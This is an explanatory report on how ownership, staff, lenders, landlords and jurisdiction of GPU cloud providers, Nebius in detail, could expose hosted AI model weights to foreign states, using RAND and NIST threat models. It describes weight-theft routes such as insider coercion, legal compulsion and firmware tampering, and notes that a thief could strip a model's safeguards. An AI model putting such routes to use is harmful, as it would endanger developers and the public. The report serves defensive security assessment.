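# Foreign ownership, engineering locations and jurisdiction of GPU cloud providers

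## What a GPU cloud provider can reach, and why its nationality matters

A GPU cloud provider rents out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run most large AI models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google do this as one of many businesses. Companies that mainly rent out GPUs, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, are called neoclouds. GPU cloud providers' customers include AI developers, who copy trained models onto the provider's machines, and a foreign intelligence service might want those copies. Whether it could get them through the provider depends partly on how well the provider secures its systems, but also on who owns the provider, where its engineers live, which governments can give it orders, and which countries its machines are in.

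"Nationality" is loose shorthand for all of this, and one company can have ties to several states. Nebius, for instance, emerged from the Russian internet company Yandex, has its headquarters in Amsterdam and trades on Nasdaq.

### Model weights on rented machines

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored as very large files, and whoever copies the files can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organization RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Besides the weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). These figures are dated, but weights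 are still valuable to a thief because running a stolen model costs far less than training one.

A model's developer also has no control over a stolen copy. Many of a model's safeguards are in the weights, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version.

Developers put such valuable files on other people's machines because few of them own enough GPUs. A large data center takes years and billions of dollars to build, while a provider may have chips ready now. A GPU can only run a model whose weights are loaded into its memory, so a usable copy stays in the provider's building for as long as the model answers users. Hosted weights are weights stored or in use on hardware that a provider operates, rather than the model's developer. The developer can encrypt the stored files and keep the keys, but an ordinary GPU computes on the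 decrypted weights.

RAND judges that an organization gains a variety of protections just by using modern cloud platforms, and a small developer worried about ordinary criminals is probably safer with a competent provider than with its own server room. Renting is riskier when attackers can get in through the provider itself. For example, moving terabytes of data is usually slow and easy to notice, but this helps the defender less when the suspect operates the network, runs the storage system and keeps the logs.

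### Who stands between the developer and the chip

The developer's contract may name only the cloud company, but other companies can have access to the machine. Many GPU clouds lease space from a data-center landlord, who controls the doors, cameras, power and cooling, and whose technicians may swap parts on a tenant's behalf. Even the cooling system can give attackers a way in. According to RAND, attackers got into the network of the US retailer Target through its heating and ventilation system and exposed the financial data of 110 million customers.

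Hardware vendors supply the GPUs, the servers and the firmware, which is the built-in software that starts and controls a machine beneath its operating system. Their code runs on every customer's machine, including those they may never log in to. Support contractors log in to fix or monitor machines, often with their own credentials. A hacking group based in China used a credential it had stolen from a subcontractor to enter the US federal government's Office of Personnel Management. According to RAND, the breach affected tens of millions of records from background checks.

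So foreign ties could matter at each of these companies. For example, an American cloud company could rent a data hall from a landlord with foreign owners and buy night-shift support from a firm in a third country.

### What the provider's staff can read or change

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the computing side of an AI data center into zones for computation, storage, user access and management. The scheme comes from supercomputers, where administrators use the management zone to configure machines, assign storage and networks, manage identities and monitor the system. In a commercial cloud, the corresponding software is the control plane, which the provider uses to create, configure, monitor and repair customers' machines. A person or program that can use the control plane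 beyond the limits of an ordinary customer has privileged access.

How much the provider can access depends on what the developer rents. In a managed cluster, the provider runs the hardware, the operating system and the scheduling software, and the developer submits jobs. With virtual machines, the developer administers its own operating system, but the provider's hypervisor (the program that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones) runs underneath it. With bare metal, the developer gets the whole physical server, and the provider has no software between the developer's operating system and the hardware's firmware.

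| Service form | What the provider's staff can read | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Managed cluster | Decrypted files and the memory of running jobs, through administrator rights on the machines | Installed software, user permissions, job settings and logs |
| Virtual machines | The virtual machine's memory and any unencrypted disks, through the hypervisor | Disk images, attached devices and the host system underneath |
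| Bare metal | Little by ordinary software means, but unencrypted disks and network traffic remain within reach | Firmware, startup settings, network connections and physical parts |

The table applies to services without confidential computing, which is hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and isolated from the machine's operator. Labels vary between providers. For example, if a managed cluster runs on virtual machines, both rows apply.

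Bare metal gives a curious support engineer the least access, but a patient attacker still has ways in. The provider normally keeps control of the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer inside the server that lets staff restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely. Guo and Tomlinson list this controller and the firmware that starts the machine among the threats to AI data centers. Someone who alters either one can plant code underneath the customer's operating system, where the customer's security tools may not see it. Staff also have physical access to the server. RAND warns that encryption alone does not stop a person with such access, who can install a device and wait for a legitimate user to unlock the data.

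All of this describes what a provider is technically able to do, which is more than it allows its employees to do. Approval rules, logging and small teams can keep an individual engineer from misusing that power. Nationality matters because these controls offer less protection when the managers who set the rules come under pressure. The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson does not address nationality and leaves the building, the supply chain and the personnel to later work.

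### Four routes from a state to the weights

RAND catalogued 38 ways to steal model weights and looked for real precedents for each. Those that depend on a provider's nationality appear under several headings, including supply chain, physical access and human intelligence. In each, a state acts through power over the owners, pressure on the staff, legal orders to the company, or control of the territory where the machines are located.

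An investor can use ownership to gain access without anyone at the target company noticing. It can take a stake that looks innocent, then use its position to promote a partnership or a piece of software that gives it access. In one precedent, the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and used it to obtain the classified information of dozens of countries over several decades.

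Staff are a more direct target than shareholders, because an engineer with privileged access can copy information that a shareholder can only ask about. A state may pay or threaten such an engineer, or train a candidate and wait for the company to hire them. The recruiter doesn't have to reveal that they work for a state. Threats are more credible when an employee has family inside the state's borders. Russia, for example, has been accused of threatening to kill the families of Ukrainian intelligence officers to make them spy.

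Legal compulsion is a binding demand by a state that a company or person hand over data or help obtain it. The state doesn't need deception, because the company itself provides the access, and the law may forbid the company to tell the customer. Authoritarian states are not the only ones that use this power. In the United States, the FBI used a wiretap tool called Carnivore in the late 1990s and early 2000s to monitor internet use under court authorization. A developer outside the United States therefore faces the same kind of question about an American provider as an American developer does about a foreign one.

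A state can physically seize machines on its territory. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the military sent armed soldiers into data centers across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. RAND rates a military takeover as enormously costly for the attacker and likely to provoke retaliation, but that reasoning applies better to a foreign army than to a government acting at home. Seizing a server does not necessarily give the state the model weights, because a GPU loses its memory contents when the power goes off and encrypted disks are useless without keys. Soldiers may therefore need an engineer's cooperation as well.

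None of these four cases involved AI models, but they show that states have used each method, or been credibly accused of using it, to obtain other things. How easily a state could use the same method to obtain a particular developer's model weights depends on the type of cloud service, who holds the encryption keys and the people involved.

### Grades of attacker and grades of defense

In 2024, after interviewing 32 experts, RAND published a scale for comparing attackers as different as a teenager with a password list and a national intelligence agency. It sorts attacks into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and infrastructure behind a single operation. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the category of attack that a system can withstand.

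| Attack category | Comparable effort | Typical attackers | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers, or stronger groups making a minor effort | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
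| OC4 | 100 people of varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure and legal cover | Many foreign intelligence agencies in their standard operations | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with state access built up over decades | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations | SL5 |

The claims in the table are weaker for the higher security levels. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly" thwart most operations in the top category, OC5. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at that time. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The claims for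 the upper levels are therefore informed estimates that nobody has confirmed by testing.

Foreign ties fit this scale awkwardly because its figures describe how much effort an operation involves, and leverage over the provider reduces the effort a state needs. Insiders appear in OC3 despite their small budgets because their access makes up for the lack of money. A state that controls a provider's owner or can coerce one of the provider's engineers has an insider's access and the resources of OC4 or OC5. RAND acknowledges part of the problem. Most of its analysis of states assumes that a foreign government steals in secret, but it cautions that organizations will find their weights much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a record of using state power within their own borders. It also holds that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against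 another, so excellent network security does not offset a compromised owner. RAND therefore recommends investor vetting at SL4.

Later work has extended the scale without changing its basic grades. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, keeps the same five attacker categories. It renames the original security levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, and adds ISL1 to ISL5 for the techniques and know-how behind a model, which can leak in a conversation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the highest level into preliminary requirements, written as additions to NIST's standard catalogue of security controls. The draft, version 0.1 from March 2026, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, so that AI developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In *A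 Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the 2024 study's lead author, has since proposed a US national effort toward the same goal.

### Exposure, capability and evidence of use

People who argue about foreign providers often conflate three claims that need different proof. Exposure means a route to the weights exists. Capability means a particular state could use that route to obtain them, given its intelligence services, its laws and the provider's defenses. Evidence of use means a documented case of a state doing so.

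If an engineer with administrator rights on a managed cluster has parents living in a state with an aggressive intelligence service, that is exposure, and a staff list and an access log are enough to establish it. The service has the capability to exploit that exposure only if it can identify the engineer, apply pressure that works, and get a very large set of files past any monitoring the engineer does not control. Only something like a court record, a forensic report or a credible confession would show that the service had used this capability.

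There is very little public evidence that such access has been used. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no confirmed, publicly documented cases of model weight theft as of December 2025, although intruders had breached other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email. RAND had earlier counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Neither leak is publicly known to have involved a state or a GPU cloud.

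That record deserves only limited weight. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. A provider that hands over a copy under a secret order leaves no break-in to discover. The lack of known cases is fair evidence against frequent, clumsy theft but weak evidence against rare, careful theft. Secrecy is not evidence that theft has happened, and neither is the presence of a foreign shareholder or a foreign-born engineer.

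## How shareholders, lenders and landlords gain power over a provider

A shareholder in a GPU cloud provider that wants a customer's model weights has to get them from someone with privileged access, because owning shares does not itself give access to the provider's systems. The shareholder's legal rights determine how much influence it has over that person. Lenders and landlords have different rights, some of which give them closer access to the machines than most shareholders have.

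### From votes to the control plane

Whoever holds more than half the votes in a company can usually elect most of its directors. The directors appoint the chief executive, who appoints the head of infrastructure, who decides which engineers may use the control plane. This can all be lawful even if the majority owner is a foreign state. The owner exceeds its rights if it has a manager tell an engineer to copy a customer's files, because copying them would normally breach the customer's contract and often break the law. The engineer might refuse or warn the customer, so a careful owner would do better to put its own people in the job or order a software change whose purpose the staff do not recognize.

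A large stake does not always carry many votes. At CoreWeave, a Class A share has one vote and a Class B share, held mainly by its founders, has ten. CoreWeave's quarterly report (2026) lists 447.6 million Class A and 98.0 million Class B shares at the end of April 2026, so Class B made up 18% of the shares but about 69% of the votes. In May, the chipmaker Nvidia reported holding 47.2 million Class A shares, according to *Nvidia aumenta participação na CoreWeave e Intel* (2026). That is nearly 9% of the company but only about 3% of the votes. The founders' control can also weaken. Class B had about 72% of the votes three months before the April count, based on the share counts in CoreWeave's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026).

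Investors without a majority can negotiate other rights:

- A board seat lets the investor's nominee vote on budgets and senior appointments and read board papers, which may describe security incidents and major customers. Directors owe duties to the company and generally may not pass its secrets to the investor who nominated them. Even a disloyal director would still need an insider to copy the weights, though the board papers might help a state choose whom to approach.
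- A veto lets an investor block certain decisions, such as a sale of the company or a large loan. It does not let the investor order anyone to do anything, but the investor can withhold consent until the company agrees to something else, such as a partnership with a supplier that would get access to the systems.
- Information rights usually cover accounts and budgets, and sometimes site visits or meetings with managers. Customers' files fall outside them, so an employee would have to hand over more than the investor is entitled to.
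- A right to appoint an executive depends on the post. A finance chief sees invoices and contracts, while a technology chief can approve new administrator accounts.

These rights are usually in a shareholders' agreement, which private companies rarely publish.

### Finding the real owner

The legal shareholder is the person or firm listed on the company's register, who may be a nominee holding shares for someone else. The beneficial owner may be a different party, and the term has two meanings. In US securities law it means the person who can vote or sell the shares, while in anti-money-laundering rules it means the individual who ultimately owns or controls the company.

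Boardroom Alpha, a data service on listed companies, ranks the investment firm Magnetar first among CoreWeave's top ten institutional holders, with 8.6%. Two Vanguard units follow with 3.2% and 3.1%, and BlackRock appears twice, with 2.0% and 1.7%. Vanguard and BlackRock manage money for millions of savers, who bear the gains and losses but generally do not vote the shares. Nvidia is missing from the top ten even though its reported holding was about as large as Magnetar's, so a developer checking a provider should not rely on a single list.

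A passive holder wants a return and leaves decisions to management. In the United States, an investor with more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must report the stake, and can generally use a shorter form if it does not seek to influence control. Filing the shorter form is evidence of how the investor behaves now, but its intentions can change, as can those of whoever controls it. A developer with a five-year contract would want to know if they did.

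### What lenders can take

GPU clouds borrow heavily to buy chips and offer the chips as security. In March 2026 CoreWeave borrowed $8.5 billion against GPUs and a customer contract, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). The lender gets a lien, which is a claim on the pledged property, but has no right to use or open the machines as long as the borrower keeps to the terms. The lender can usually demand financial reports, and sometimes an inspection of the equipment.

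Loan terms can give lenders some say in who uses a provider's machines, without giving them access to the data customers store there. Under one loan, CoreWeave may rent capacity to new customers when the original contracts end, but only if it meets criteria in the credit agreement.

Lenders' power grows when a borrower defaults by missing a payment or breaking another important term. Investors in CoreWeave's bonds due in 2030, for example, may then be able to demand all their money at once, according to a filing with the SEC, the US securities regulator. Lenders with liens can also take the property securing their loans. CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2025) shows a typical arrangement, in which a subsidiary borrows the money, a holding company pledges assets as security, and CoreWeave itself guarantees the debt. Japan's MUFG Bank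 administers the loan, and U.S. Bank acts as collateral agent, which means it holds the security on the lenders' behalf.

In loans built this way, the lenders can generally enforce their claim by repossessing the servers or by taking over the pledged shares. Repossession gives them no usable weights if the machines are unplugged and the disks are encrypted. Taking over the shares is more dangerous for hosted weights, because the lenders then own a subsidiary whose machines are still running and need someone to operate them. They may keep the old provider on or bring in another company, whose engineers would need privileged access.

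Some contracts also contain step-in rights, which let a lender or its chosen operator take over the provider's duties before the customer can cancel. The customer normally has to sign such an agreement, so a developer that is the customer can insist on approving the replacement operator and on having time to delete its model weights before the takeover.

A loan can change hands before the borrower defaults. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes a later CoreWeave loan as set up so that investors can sell their shares of the debt. A small buyer usually cannot seize assets on its own, because the agent acts on the instructions of a majority. A supplier that guarantees a loan can also become a creditor, since a guarantor that pays a borrower's debt can usually take over the lender's claims. In February 2026 The Information reported that the chipmaker AMD would backstop a $300 million loan to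 Crusoe, another US provider.

### What a landlord can reach

The power, building, chips and service in one data center can each have a different owner (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)*). A landlord may enter the tenant's space for repairs and emergencies, and may be able to lock the tenant out for unpaid rent, but a normal lease doesn't allow the landlord to open the tenant's servers. To reach model weights, someone working for the landlord would have to tamper with a running machine, or remove disks and obtain the encryption keys.

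Landlords have a more ordinary kind of leverage, because they can affect whether the service runs at all. Nebius rents a site in Vineland, New Jersey, from DataOne, and a change in DataOne's power supply has delayed computing capacity that Nebius owes Microsoft by several months, according to UA.News' *Nebius plans $40 billion AI infrastructure spending in 2027*. The Microsoft contract is worth up to $19.4 billion. The delay gave DataOne no access to data, but a landlord that can delay so much business is in a good position to ask its tenant for favors.

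A landlord can also have ties to a state. Nebius plans to rent up to 50 megawatts in the Saudi development of Neom under a deal involving Humain, according to ServerNews' *Nebius арендует до 50 МВт в дата-центре в городе будущего Неом*. The Saudi sovereign wealth fund set up Humain, an AI company, so the Saudi state would have influence over the site without owning any Nebius shares.

### Eight GPU clouds compared

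The CoreWeave row uses the 2026 share data given above. The other rows reflect what the companies had disclosed or announced by the end of 2025, and later funding rounds may have changed them. For private companies, the lead investor in a funding round is often the only large shareholder publicly known, and it may not be the largest.

| Provider and home country | Largest known holders | State-linked investors | Main data-center countries |
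|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, United States (listed) | Founders, through Class B votes; Magnetar; Nvidia | None in Boardroom Alpha's top ten institutions | United States, United Kingdom, Norway, Sweden, Spain |
| IREN, Australia (listed) | Co-founders Daniel and William Roberts, through shares with extra votes | None known among the largest holders | United States, Canada |
| Lambda, United States (private) | Full list not disclosed; TWG Global led a 2025 round, and Nvidia is an investor | None among known lead investors | United States |
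| Crusoe, United States (private) | Full list not disclosed; Valor Equity Partners and Mubadala Capital led a 2025 round | Mubadala Capital, part of an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund | United States, Iceland, Norway |
| Nscale, United Kingdom (private) | Full list not disclosed; Norway's Aker led a 2025 round, and Nvidia is an investor | None among known lead investors | Norway, United Kingdom; projects in Portugal and the United States |
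| Fluidstack, founded in the United Kingdom (private) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | United States; a project in France |
| Firmus, Australia and Singapore (private) | Full list not disclosed; Ellerston Capital and Nvidia invested in 2025 | None among known lead investors | Australia, Singapore |
| Core42, United Arab Emirates (subsidiary) | The Emirati AI group G42 | Mubadala, through G42 | United Arab Emirates, United States, France |

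Abu Dhabi's sovereign money is behind both Core42 and Crusoe, but its position in each is very different. Core42 belongs to G42, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Anyone assessing Core42 should assume that the Emirati state can influence senior appointments. Crusoe is an American company, and Mubadala Capital is one of its many investors. Outsiders can't tell how much influence Mubadala Capital has, because Crusoe does not publish its full shareholder list or the rights attached to each stake.

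Nvidia is the most frequent investor in these providers. Its holdings include 9.3% of Nebius, according to The Moscow Times' *Nvidia Reveals 9.3% Stake in AI Cloud Firm Nebius, Sending Shares Higher* (2026). These shares add little to the technical power it already has over the providers as their hardware supplier.

### Whether a minority stake matters

A fund with 2% of a listed company and no special rights gains no technical access from its stake. It can vote, sell its shares and read the company's public disclosures, but to get model weights it would have to recruit an insider or hack in, like any outsider. The Crypto AG case does not show that a minority stake gives technical access, because the CIA and German intelligence bought the whole company.

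A small stake can give an investor more power over a provider when other agreements come with it. In 2024 Microsoft bought a minority share of G42 for $1.5 billion and received a board seat, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The shares gave Microsoft no access to G42's systems, but the cloud agreement made Microsoft the operator of machines that G42 used. A state-linked investor could seek a similar position by combining a small stake with a contract for software, support or staff. *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists operational relationships and infrastructure dependencies, along with ownership, among the ways the US government fears foreign entities could reach sensitive information.

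A developer learns more from an investor's side agreements than from the size of its stake. If it has no board seat, veto or commercial contract, a small stake gives the investor's home state little additional power over the provider.

### The layers of the Tallinn site

Nebius is renting 22 megawatts of capacity at Greenergy Data Centers in Hüüru, a village outside Tallinn, and expects to start operating there before the end of 2026. The landlord is MCF Group Estonia, which has 15 employees and two management-board members, according to register data in Regia.ee's *MCF Group Estonia OÜ*. The law firm Simmons & Simmons says it advised the landlord's side in *Advised in negotiations on a 22MW data centre leasing agreement*.

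Tensor Genesis became a shareholder in the landlord, MCF, shortly before the Nebius announcement, buying 25.5%, according to Деловые ведомости's *Ведущие предприниматели Эстонии приобрели крупную долю в дата-центре* (2026). The Estonian businessman Kristjan Rahu's investment company owns 33.4% of Tensor Genesis, giving it an indirect interest of about 8.5% in MCF. The Three Seas Initiative Investment Fund still has the majority, as its lawyers confirm in Ellex's *Greenergy Data Centers, the largest data centre in the Baltics*, although one news report described the Tensor group as the owner of the data center.

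Several states have backed that fund. Its early shareholders came from countries including Poland, Romania, Estonia, Latvia, Slovenia and Hungary, according to the Bulgarian development bank BDB, which also joined. These states have only a remote influence on the building. Croatia's development bank, HBOR, also invests in the fund but takes no part in choosing companies, according to its *Three Seas Initiative Investment Fund*. A private firm, Amber Infrastructure, advises the fund and manages its assets.

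| Layer | Lawful power | What it would still need to reach weights |
|---|---|---|
| Development banks in the Three Seas fund | Rights as investors in the fund | Influence over the fund's decisions, then over MCF and someone with access to the machines |
| MCF's shareholders: the fund and Tensor Genesis | Votes and representatives on a joint supervisory board | An MCF manager or technician willing to act against the tenant |
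| MCF, the landlord | Control of the building, its power and its entrances, subject to the lease | Tampering with Nebius's servers, or disks together with their keys |
| Nebius, the tenant and cloud provider | Operation and repair of the servers through the control plane | An engineer who misuses privileged access, and a way past any encryption the customer controls |

The joint supervisory board is new, but MCF's existing managers continue to run daily operations, according to Data Centre & Network News' *Greenergy Data Centers secures new investor*. The number of seats each side has and any vetoes Tensor obtained are not public, so it is unclear whether Tensor's quarter of the shares gives it more than a quarter of the influence.

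MCF also has other tenants to protect. In August 2026 it received payments from the Estonian state's communications foundation and from CR14, a defense foundation that runs cyber exercises, so the Estonian government has its own interest in who enters the building. Visitors need clearance in advance, and Mission Critical's *The Baltic States Get Their First Large Scale Data Center* describes 360 cameras and biometric identification. These measures can keep intruders out of the building, but they can't prevent a Nebius engineer from logging in from another country. Public debate in Estonia has therefore focused on Nebius, the tenant. The economy minister told ERR News, in *Baltics' first AI factory to open in Estonia*, that the government had consulted the security agencies about Nebius's background and workforce.

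## Nebius: what was separated from Yandex and what remains

Nebius Group N.V. is the same legal company as Yandex N.V., the former Dutch parent of Russia's largest internet group. It became the group's parent in 2007 and joined Nasdaq in 2011, according to its *Form 20-F* (2025), the annual report for 2024. The Russian business left the company in 2024, although people often describe Nebius as the spin-off. The company kept its founder, its stock listing, several hundred engineers, a data center in Finland and a few young businesses, including the GPU cloud.

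### The Russian state's power over Yandex

Yandex's parent, Yandex N.V., was Dutch, but most of its staff and revenue were in Russia, which gave the Russian state considerable leverage. Part of that leverage came from a "priority share" that Yandex N.V. issued in 2009 to Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, for one euro. The share let Sberbank block any investor from building a stake of more than 25%.

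In 2019 a Russian member of parliament proposed a 20% cap on foreign ownership of important internet companies. Yandex responded with a governance change that moved its special share from Sberbank to a new Public Interest Foundation, whose board members came from Russian universities, business associations and Yandex's management. The foundation could block anyone from accumulating 10% of the company and could nominate two of the 12 directors of the Dutch parent. Through a board committee, it also had a say over transfers of important technology and of Russian users' data to foreigners. The lawmaker then withdrew his bill.

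Legal orders gave the Russian state a more direct route to users' data than the special share did. In 2011 Yandex's payment service gave the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, details of people who had donated to the anti-corruption campaigner Alexei Navalny. In June 2019 the Russian news outlet RBC reported that the FSB had demanded encryption keys for Yandex's email and file-storage services. Yandex replied that it could obey the law without violating users' privacy. Within days, officials and the company said they had found a solution, but they did not publish its terms.

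The dispute over keys is the closest precedent in Yandex's history for what a state might want from a GPU cloud, because the FSB was asking Yandex for the means to read customers' stored files. Outsiders still don't know whether the FSB got the keys, narrower access, or nothing.

### The sale and the return to Nasdaq

Nasdaq suspended trading in Yandex N.V. in February 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In June the European Union sanctioned Arkady Volozh, Yandex's co-founder and chief executive, saying that Yandex promoted state media in its search results and demoted or removed content critical of the Kremlin. Volozh, who had lived in Israel since 2014, resigned from his posts. In August 2023 he publicly condemned the invasion.

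On February 5, 2024, Yandex N.V. agreed to sell all its businesses in Russia, and related ones in some other countries, to a group of Yandex's Russian managers and private investors. These businesses made up more than 95% of the group's revenue, assets and employees. Shareholders approved the deal in March. The first part of the sale closed on May 17 and the rest on July 12.

The price was 475 billion rubles. News reports give figures between $5 billion and $5.4 billion, mostly because they used exchange rates from different dates. The buyers paid partly in cash and partly in Yandex N.V.'s own Class A shares. The price was low because Russia required sellers from countries it considered unfriendly, including the Netherlands, to accept a discount of at least half. According to RTVI's *«Сдаст всё»* (2026), a Russian-language news report, Volozh later said that he and the colleagues who emigrated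 had permission to leave with some of their property.

The EU removed Volozh from its sanctions list in March 2024, while the sale was under way. He returned to run the company, which became Nebius Group that August. Trading resumed on October 21, 2024, and in December Nvidia, Accel and Orbis invested $700 million. News that Volozh had given up his Russian citizenship came out in early 2026. His removal from the list means that the EU no longer saw grounds to freeze his assets, but it does not show that Nebius or its staff passed a security review.

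### Who controls the votes

The special share seems to have disappeared with the Russian business. The cover of Nebius's 2024 annual report lists only Class A and Class B shares as outstanding. Class A shares have one vote each and Class B shares have ten.

At the end of 2025, Nebius had 219,465,088 Class A and 33,551,883 Class B shares. Class B made up 13.3% of the shares but had 60.5% of the votes. On March 31, 2026, Class B had 60.3% of the votes, based on the 220,406,311 Class A and 33,491,883 Class B shares reported in the company's first-quarter results (Nebius, 2026).

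A family trust that Volozh established holds most of the Class B shares. In March 2025 the trust had about 55% of all votes and about 13% of the economic interest, which works out to roughly 30.6 million Class B shares. The number of Class B shares has since fallen by about 2.2 million. Even if the whole decline came from the trust's shares, the trust would still have had about 51% of the votes in March 2026.

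Nvidia's 9.3% stake in Nebius gives it far less power than a stake of that size usually would. Tolomia (2026), in *Nebius stock surged after Nvidia disclosed a 9.3% stake*, put the holding at about 22.26 million shares. Arkolith's *Nvidia's Nebius Stake Turns on Warrant Clock* splits it into 1,190,476 ordinary Class A shares and 21,065,936 shares that Nvidia did not yet own but had the right to obtain later under a warrant. Nvidia paid about $2 billion for the warrant in March 2026 and could not use it before September 11. The 9.3% also appears to be a percentage of Class A shares alone, since the same holding would be about 8% of all Nebius shares.

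| Holder | Votes in March 2026 | Votes if Nvidia uses the whole warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Volozh's family trust, if it kept its 2025 holding | 55% | 53% |
| Other Class B holders | 5% | 5% |
| Nvidia | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Other Class A holders | 40% | 38% |

In May 2026 Situational Awareness, a fund run by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, disclosed a large stake in Nebius. Invezz's *Nebius stock jumps as ex-OpenAI researcher reveals major AI bet* (2026) described the fund as Nebius's largest shareholder, but it can't be the largest by votes, because the trust holds a majority of them.

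The trust can decide who joins the board, but removing a director is harder. Removal requires two-thirds of the votes cast, and those votes must represent at least half of the share capital. With 55% of all votes, the trust could reach two-thirds on its own only if turnout was below about 82%.

Public records show no Russian state shareholder with power over Nebius's board. To influence the company through its owners, the Russian state would have to win over or threaten the family behind the trust, and Volozh has condemned the war and given up his Russian citizenship. The concentration of votes is still a risk, because pressure on this one family could affect who runs the company, and other shareholders could not outvote it.

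### Ties cut, inherited and unknown

Under "General Risks" in its annual report for 2024, Nebius says it has no operations, employees or revenue in Russia, no Russian customers, suppliers or business partners, and no interest in any Russian business. It also reports an operational, legal, staffing and technical review to make sure that no old connections remained. Nebius warns that its Russian "legacy" could still cause problems, such as slower checks by new customers and banks.

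The company made these statements in a securities filing and could be sued if they were false. But the risk factor describes the review in one sentence, without saying who carried it out or what they tested. It also treats the company's past as a business inconvenience. A company can truthfully report that it has no employees in Russia even if many of its employees are Russian citizens with parents there.

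| Tie | Cut | Inherited | Not publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | All interests in Russian businesses | The founder's voting control | Who holds the remaining Class B shares |
| Code | The old cloud platform, which Nebius reports having rebuilt | A 28% stake in ClickHouse, a database company that grew out of an internal project | How much earlier code or design survived the rebuilding |
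| Staff | All employees in Russia | Several hundred engineers who left with Volozh | How many are Russian citizens, and which of them have privileged access |
| Data centers | All sites in Russia | The site at Mäntsälä in Finland, which dates from a 2015 agreement | Whether equipment from before the sale is still in use |
| Licenses | The Yandex brand | Open-source software that Yandex published, which anyone may use | Whether Nebius has private rights to other Yandex code |
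| Relatives in Russia | None, since a corporate sale cannot end family ties | The families of engineers who emigrated | How many staff have close relatives there |

Any code Nebius shares with Yandex is probably a limited security risk. If parts of Nebius's control plane came from Yandex, engineers at Yandex in Russia might know its weak points, but they would still have to break in. Many other people could have similar knowledge, because an archive of Yandex's source code appeared on a hacker forum in January 2023, and Yandex confirmed it came from an internal repository. Nebius describes its current cloud platform, launched in October 2024, as completely rebuilt. An independent code audit could confirm this, but Nebius does not appear to have published one.

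Staff are the more serious remaining link to Yandex. Nebius had 1,371 employees in March 2025, most of them engineers, from more than 50 nationalities. The company advertises a team that has worked together for more than a decade, so much of that experience must come from Yandex. The team also has deeper access to the machines than staff at many other providers, because Nebius designs its own servers and racks and writes its own cloud software. Customers can choose between managed services and bare metal. Nebius says its hardware is easy enough to maintain that one engineer can manage thousands of servers. This saves money, but it also means that a state might need to recruit only one person to reach many machines.

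None of this makes a former Yandex engineer a likely spy. Many of them left Russia because of the war and made considerable sacrifices to do so, and some may be more alert to the FSB's methods than an American colleague would be. The narrower security questions are whether the Russian state can threaten someone an engineer cares about, and whether that engineer could copy a customer's weights without a second person noticing. Nationality is at most a rough guide to the first. The second depends on Nebius's internal controls, whatever the engineer's nationality.

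### The debate in Estonia

In late July 2026 Nebius was advertising jobs in Tallinn for data-center technicians, an infrastructure engineer and IT managers. It would not explain its plans, according to ERR News' *Tech firm Nebius hiring push fuels speculation over Estonia data center plans*. In August it announced the site at Hüüru, and a dispute over the company's origins began almost immediately.

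The Estonian newspaper Postimees reported that Nebius's background alarmed security experts. It wrote that Nebius had officially broken with Russia but carried the burden of past cooperation with the FSB. Any cooperation before the sale was Yandex's. That history is a reason to look closely at anyone now at Nebius who dealt with the FSB at the time, but it doesn't show that the relationship continued.

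Estonia's Internal Security Service (Kapo) was mainly interested in people connected to the company who have ties to Russia. Its spokeswoman, Marta Tuul, said as a general point about citizenship that Russian citizens have a duty of loyalty to Russia and must fulfill it in a war or crisis, according to *Hüürusse tehisarukeskust rajava ettevõtte taust äratas kapo tähelepanu*, a report by the Estonian public broadcaster ERR. The report mentions no accusation against a particular employee and no incident at any Nebius site.

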